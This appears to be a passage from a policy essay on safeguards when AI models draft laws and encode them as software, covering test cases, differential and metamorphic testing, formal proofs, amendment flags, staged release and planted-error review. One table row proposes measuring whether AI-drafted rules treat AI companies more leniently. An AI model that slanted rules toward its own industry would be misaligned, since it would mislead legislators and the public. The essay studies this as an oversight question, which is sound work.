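| Time from a vote changing a rule to the change in people's payments | Grows | Shrinks, because code is quicker to update |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch in AI drafts | Falls as they lose practice | Holds steady or rises |
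| How well officials can explain a rule without AI's help | Declines | Stays about the same |
| Independent lawyers' accuracy on test cases without AI | Declines as the law changes | Stays about the same |
| Share of new rules that skip public comment | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Identical mistakes in laws from places that use the same model | Become common | Stay rare |
| Strictness of AI-drafted rules for AI companies, compared with other industries | More lenient | No difference |

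No single measure covers all three outcomes. A rise in rules that skip public comment would suggest that officials are taking power, even if they understood every rule. Officials who don't want more power could still lose track of the rules, and a decline in their ability to explain them would suggest that this is happening.

The last measure in the table could produce evidence almost immediately. Researchers could ask several models to draft a duty to report serious accidents, once for AI developers and once for chemical plants, changing only the industry in the instructions. Lawyers would then compare the exemptions, deadlines and penalties. Some differences would be justified, because a chemical leak and a software failure need different responses. Experienced human drafters should therefore do the same exercise for comparison.

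Most of the other measures need a baseline from before AI drafting became routine. Official records can still show how long past amendments took to reach the software. But nobody can now test how well the drafters of 2020 understood their own bills, and it may already be hard to find an office in Congress that drafts without AI.

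## Which safeguards work, and against which failures?

The safeguards that might prevent a loss of control address four separate failures: code that misstates the law from the start, code that goes out of date, errors that reach thousands of people, and human review that exists only in name. A complete version history, for example, does not help a family if the first version of the code misread the Act.

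| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | Code beside the clause it implements | In use in France; did not prevent errors in New Zealand |
| Wrong translation | Official test cases | In use for French income tax, but private |
| Wrong translation | Comparing independent encodings | Has found real errors in tax and benefit software |
| Wrong translation | Formal verification | Works on parts of US tax forms |
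| Outdated code | Versions tied to dates | In use; effect on errors unmeasured |
| Outdated code | Flags when a clause changes | No known measurement |
| Mass harm | Staged release, halts to recovery, reasons that cite the clause | No known trial with encoded law |
| Review in name only | Neutral defaults, equal burdens, volume limits, planted errors | Untested in lawmaking |

### Code beside the clause, and official test cases

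Keeping each piece of code beside the clause it implements, as Catala does, takes little effort and lets a reviewer check one page instead of matching up two documents. But this layout doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the page. New Zealand's team, for example, printed its faulty subsidy formula right beside the English that contradicted it. For software already running with no links to the law, Kaptijn and Klaver suggest working backwards from the code to the statute and correcting misreadings along the way.

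A test case is an invented household with the right answer attached. If Parliament published fifty of them with the Rates Rebate Act, every council and software company could run the same tests. Because each test includes an answer, somebody with authority would also have to decide what a family should get when a child lives with them half the time. The UK's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* is a non-digital precedent. It came with a schedule of worked examples and provided that the rest of the Act would prevail over any example that conflicted with it.

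The French tax administration has a large set of test cases written by lawyers. Bae reports that Mlang, an independent tool for running the administration's tax code, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. But the cases are private, so a company writing its own tax software can't use them.

Even a few test cases can reveal a serious omission. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes a US government study that tried four invented taxpayers on free tax programs for 2005. Several programs had no question about the special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, so people entitled to it would have missed it.

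Testing the code on a few typical households is not enough. When Han and colleagues repaired their tax programs using at most two sample returns per form, those returns covered 94.6% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches in the code. Most of a statute's exceptions are in the branches, so drafters should write a test case for every exception, including rarely used ones.

### Two programs and four households

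Differential testing means running independently written programs on the same cases and examining every disagreement. It takes much less work than writing test cases because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance.

Suppose two programmers separately encode the rates rebate as programs A and B. Program A divides a household's excess income by eight exactly, while program B counts only complete steps of $8. Program B also omits the extra $500 for each dependant when it applies the SuperGold threshold. Both programs wrongly leave in-work tax credits out of income.

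| Household, each with rates of $2,800 | Program A | Program B | Correct rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired couple with a card, income $48,000 | $830 | $830 | $830 |
| Cardholder raising a grandchild, income $56,000 | $622.50 | $560 | $622.50 |
| Family with one child, income $45,000 | $348.75 | $349 | Unclear |
| Family with one child, income $46,110, including $2,000 of in-work credits | $460 | $460 | $210 |

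The comparison flags the cases of the grandparent and the family on $45,000 for a lawyer, who would find a bug in one and an ambiguity in the Act in the other. The lawyer would never see the last family's case, because both programs overpay that family by the same $250.

Researchers already check tax software by comparing the results of separate programs. PolicyEngine, an open-source model of US taxes and benefits, has a tool that runs it and TAXSIM, a much older calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research, on the same households. The tool treats results within $15 of each other as a match and records every mismatch. According to PolicyEngine's *The next chapter of TAXSIM*, the project has compared the two since 2021 on thousands of households from a government survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has since added its own model to the comparison. When two programs disagree,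 a third can suggest which one to examine first, though it can't establish what the law means.

The PolicyEngine comparison has gaps that an agency copying it should avoid. It covers single people and couples who file jointly, so it can't test the rules for spouses who file separately. For tax years before 2021, PolicyEngine's tool passes the calculation to TAXSIM, so agreement in those years wouldn't test PolicyEngine's own calculations. PolicyEngine is also building a replacement for TAXSIM. If its developers resolved mismatches by copying TAXSIM, the two programs would agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that either is correct.

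Both programs also need identical inputs. In *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, compared two models' estimates of how tax changes would affect revenue. The estimates of the ten-year gain from a higher top rate of income tax were close, at $459 billion and $465 billion, but the estimates of the loss from a larger deduction for some business owners were $199 billion and $67 billion. CRS links the difficulty of estimating that loss to missing data, because the tax records behind both models lack the business figures that determine the deduction and each model has to estimate them. A government that compared only such totals could spend weeks looking for a legal error when the difference came from the input data.

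### Testing without a right answer

Testers can check a single program by comparing its outputs for related cases. If two taxpayers are identical except that one is blind, the blind taxpayer should not owe more, whatever the exact amounts are. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations and checked them on OpenTaxSolver, the free program that Han's team later used. For some relations, their tool generated more than 36,000 random taxpayers in 15 minutes. The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed to apply the income limit for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It also usually allowed the credit to married people filing separately, who were not eligible that year. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed both tests, so an update had probably introduced the faults. Users could face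 penalties for such errors, because US tax courts don't accept the misuse of tax software as a defence.

The method finds only errors that break a relation somebody thought of. The relation that an extra dependant must never lower the rebate would not catch the error in program B, which gives the grandparent $560 with or without the grandchild. The tester would need a stricter relation, that an extra dependant must raise the rebate of anyone on the sliding part of the scale.

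Comparing more than two taxpayers also helps, because a program that taxed everyone at the same rate would pass a two-person test of whether the higher earner pays more. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) compares several related taxpayers at once, so it can check the tax rate within each income band and reject a flat-rate program.

### What a proof can establish

These tests cover only the cases somebody runs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input. For instance, it could prove that the rebate program never pays more than $830, whatever rates, income and family size an applicant enters.

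Program B would pass that check, despite its faulty threshold. A specification containing the whole formula would catch the fault, but the person writing it would have to make all the same choices as the coder. If that person also left out in-work credits, a checker could prove that the program met its specification, and the family would still get $250 too much.

The proofs by Han and colleagues have the same limit, because they compared a model's code with a reference program. If the model had repeated the reference's $400,000 error, the proof would have succeeded. An AI coding agent wrote the proofs, most of which were short, and where no proof was possible it produced an example on which the two programs differed. This makes checking much less work than it used to be.

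A specification can also build in one side of a legal dispute. Bae listed properties that model-written functions had to satisfy and sent back any function that violated one. One property was that Korean companies protected by the transitional clause must have lost their SME status by 2020. That follows from the stricter reading of the clause, which Bae labels as contested. A function that followed the more generous reading would have failed the check, even though a court might uphold that reading.

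Solvers, programs that check whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, can find contradictions between rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) uses one to check that the encoded provisions of financial statutes are consistent. The system then adds the facts of an enforcement case. If the firm broke the law, the conditions should now be impossible to satisfy together. If the solver finds no violation, the system adjusts the encoding until the solver finds one. This is a reasonable way to repair a faulty encoding when the violation is certain, but a regulator could not then cite the result as evidence of the firm's guilt.

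### Models translate, formal systems check, people decide

One popular proposal is to have language models translate legislation into code, formal systems check the result, and people make the remaining decisions. *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) tests part of this proposal on invented tax cases. A model turns the statute and the taxpayer's facts into a logic program, and a separate engine calculates the tax.

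This division helps when information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models asked directly whether a conclusion followed from a legal text often answered yes when the text left the matter open, apparently because they relied on unstated assumptions. A solver working from a formal version of the text more often reported that there was too little information. In a benefits claim, that result should lead to another question for the claimant instead of a guess.

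The solver still depends on the model's translation. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those three placed an obligation on the wrong people. One of these two had a comment in the code describing the correct rule, so a lawyer who read the comment instead of the code would have approved the mistake. With only four statements and an old model, the test is weak evidence of what current models can do.

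People can decide more sensibly if they see cases instead of code. Vernie and Grabmair had nine leading models each encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find situations where two encodings gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed in at least one situation. A model then turned some of the disagreements into short stories.

In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four of the eight encodings prohibited the system under the EU's AI Act and four did not, because they handle an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about what the wording of that exception means. A lawyer could recognise the problem within a minute from the story, but might never find it in eight diagrams of nested conditions.

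The selection contained 148 stories, about 15 for each provision. The models processed about five million tokens (word fragments) over the whole study, which probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. Direct File, the US tax authority's free filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han and colleagues. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to encode a law only once, and most of the remaining cost is the lawyers' time.

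Different models can make the same mistake when encoding a law, as two did when they misread a rule on consumer contracts. All nine models received only the provision, without related articles, guidance or case law, so a shared omission was quite likely. Nobody separately checked that each story matched the disagreement it was meant to describe.

It also matters who resolves ambiguities in the law. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, points out that tax statutes contain intended ambiguities. An official who resolves one so that the program can run has settled something that the legislature left open. For a bill, the question should go to the legislators, who can still change the wording. For a law already in force, the agency should publish the reading it chose and let people challenge it.

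Under those conditions, the proposal works well for producing and checking calculations, but it is a poor substitute for having a lawyer read the statute.

### Keeping up with amendments

Programmers use version control to record every change to a program, along with who made it and when. For law, the program must also record when each rule applies, as OpenFisca does. In Rules Foundation's *RAC (Rules as Code)*, an open-source language for tax and benefit rules, the user picks a date when preparing the program to run. Written in that style, the rebate threshold for SuperGold cardholders would look roughly like this:

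```
cardholder_threshold:
    from 2025-07-01: 45000
    from 2026-07-01: 46400
```

A program prepared for March 2026 would use $45,000, and one prepared for August 2026 would use $46,400.

A rule often needs more than one date, because it can be in force before it applies to anyone, as Korea's 2025 revenue limits were. The record should therefore include the date the law takes effect, the period it governs, and the date on which somebody changed the code. If a programmer corrects a mistake in May, the last of these lets the agency find everyone who received a wrong decision before then.

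Dated versions don't help if nobody notices an amendment. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) argues for automated updating, citing OpenTaxSolver's failure to follow new legislation. A simpler safeguard is a program that stores a copy of the clause behind each piece of code, compares it with the official text every night, and marks the code as unreviewed if a word has changed.

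Such a flag would have gone off when Australia's Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in the rules on jobseekers' penalties, but officials who thought the amendment changed nothing could have dismissed the flag in seconds. It would be safer to require a new test case before anyone can clear a flag. Here, the test case would be a jobseeker who has no reasonable excuse but whom an official decides not to penalise. The old software would have failed this test by cancelling her payment.

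Flags can't detect a court ruling that changes what a clause means without altering its text. They can also overwhelm staff. If Parliament amends a definition that 300 provisions use, the system will raise 300 flags, most of them probably harmless. Running the existing test cases under the new definition would show which results had changed, so staff could start with those.

### Limiting the damage

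Some errors will get past every check, so an agency also needs ways to keep them from reaching everyone. Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If a fault affects one claim in 100, a first stage of 1,000 claims will almost certainly include an affected claim. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 10% (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.10).

An agency usually can't start by giving a new entitlement to only 1% of the people who qualify, because the law takes effect for all of them on the same day. But in the weeks before, it can run the new software alongside officials' decisions without acting on the results. It can also automate the consequences of decisions in stages, by letting the software increase payments immediately while officials approve each cancellation.

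Staged release works only if somebody checks the early results against the law. Robodebt began as a pilot, and judging that pilot by how much money it recovered would have made income averaging look like a success.

A halt to recovery stops the agency from collecting a debt while a person disputes it. Suppose 1,000 people each dispute a debt of A$2,000, 400 of the debts are genuine, and the disputes take six months. At 5% interest, the delay costs the government A$20,000, plus any genuine debt it can no longer collect. Without the halt, it could take A$1.2 million from 600 people who owe nothing. Some people will dispute genuine debts to gain time, which would raise the cost, but the cost would have to rise a lot before it outweighed the benefit of the halt.

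For benefits, the equivalent is to keep paying until somebody decides the dispute. Writing about a proposed Dutch benefits assistant, Kaptijn and Klaver argue that a conflict over an automated decision should never leave a person unable to meet basic needs. They would also count feeling that the outcome is unfair as enough for a conflict.

Halting debt recovery for individuals protects only those who object, and most people don't. The agency should therefore also have a trigger that halts recovery for everyone. For example, if people win five of the first ten disputes about one rule, collection under that rule could stop until a lawyer has examined it. Tribunals had rejected Robodebt's income averaging often enough to set off almost any such trigger years before the government abandoned it.

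People are more likely to object if they can see what went wrong. A useful notice would give the clause and figures the program used. If program B's letter to the grandparent included "threshold $46,400, extra for dependants $0", she could spot the missing $500 without knowing any law. The program should generate this explanation from the steps it took, because a language model asked to explain the result afterwards might describe the correct rule even if the program applied a different one, as GPT-4's comment did.

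### Review that finds mistakes

SweetREX made staff write more to keep a regulation than to delete it. A neutral form would have no answer selected in advance and would ask for a two-sentence explanation of either answer. If each explanation took three minutes, HUD's staff would have needed about 54 hours for all 1,083 sections, which is little time for a decision about the department's regulations.

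Every review form needs a default for when nobody answers. For an existing regulation, the default should usually be to keep it, since that is easier to reverse. Requiring equal work to keep or delete a regulation removes the incentive to delete it, but reviewers might still fill the box with stock phrases. The best evidence for this safeguard is an indirect finding that people checking emissions figures accepted more errors when a correction took extra work.

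A daily limit on sections per reviewer would stop an agency from giving reviewers more than they can read. At 20 sections a day, each reviewer would have 24 minutes per section. Ten reviewers could still have finished HUD's 1,083 sections in six working days, while two would have needed 28. The limit would therefore mainly slow down agencies that assign too few reviewers. It might need adjusting for length and complexity, because 20 one-line provisions can be less work to review than one complicated formula.

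Planted errors are the most informative of these measures because they show how well the review works. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether staff notice. Researchers have planted errors to test physicians and AI reviewers, but no drafting office is known to do it routinely.

Suppose an office plants 50 errors in a set of AI drafts and its lawyers catch 30, a detection rate of 60%. If they also catch 12 genuine errors, the drafts probably contained about 20, so about eight remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The method also assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. An office that planted only wrong numbers would not learn how well its lawyers notice omissions, so it should also delete some exceptions. It should plant all these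 errors in copies that cannot become law, in case the lawyers miss some.
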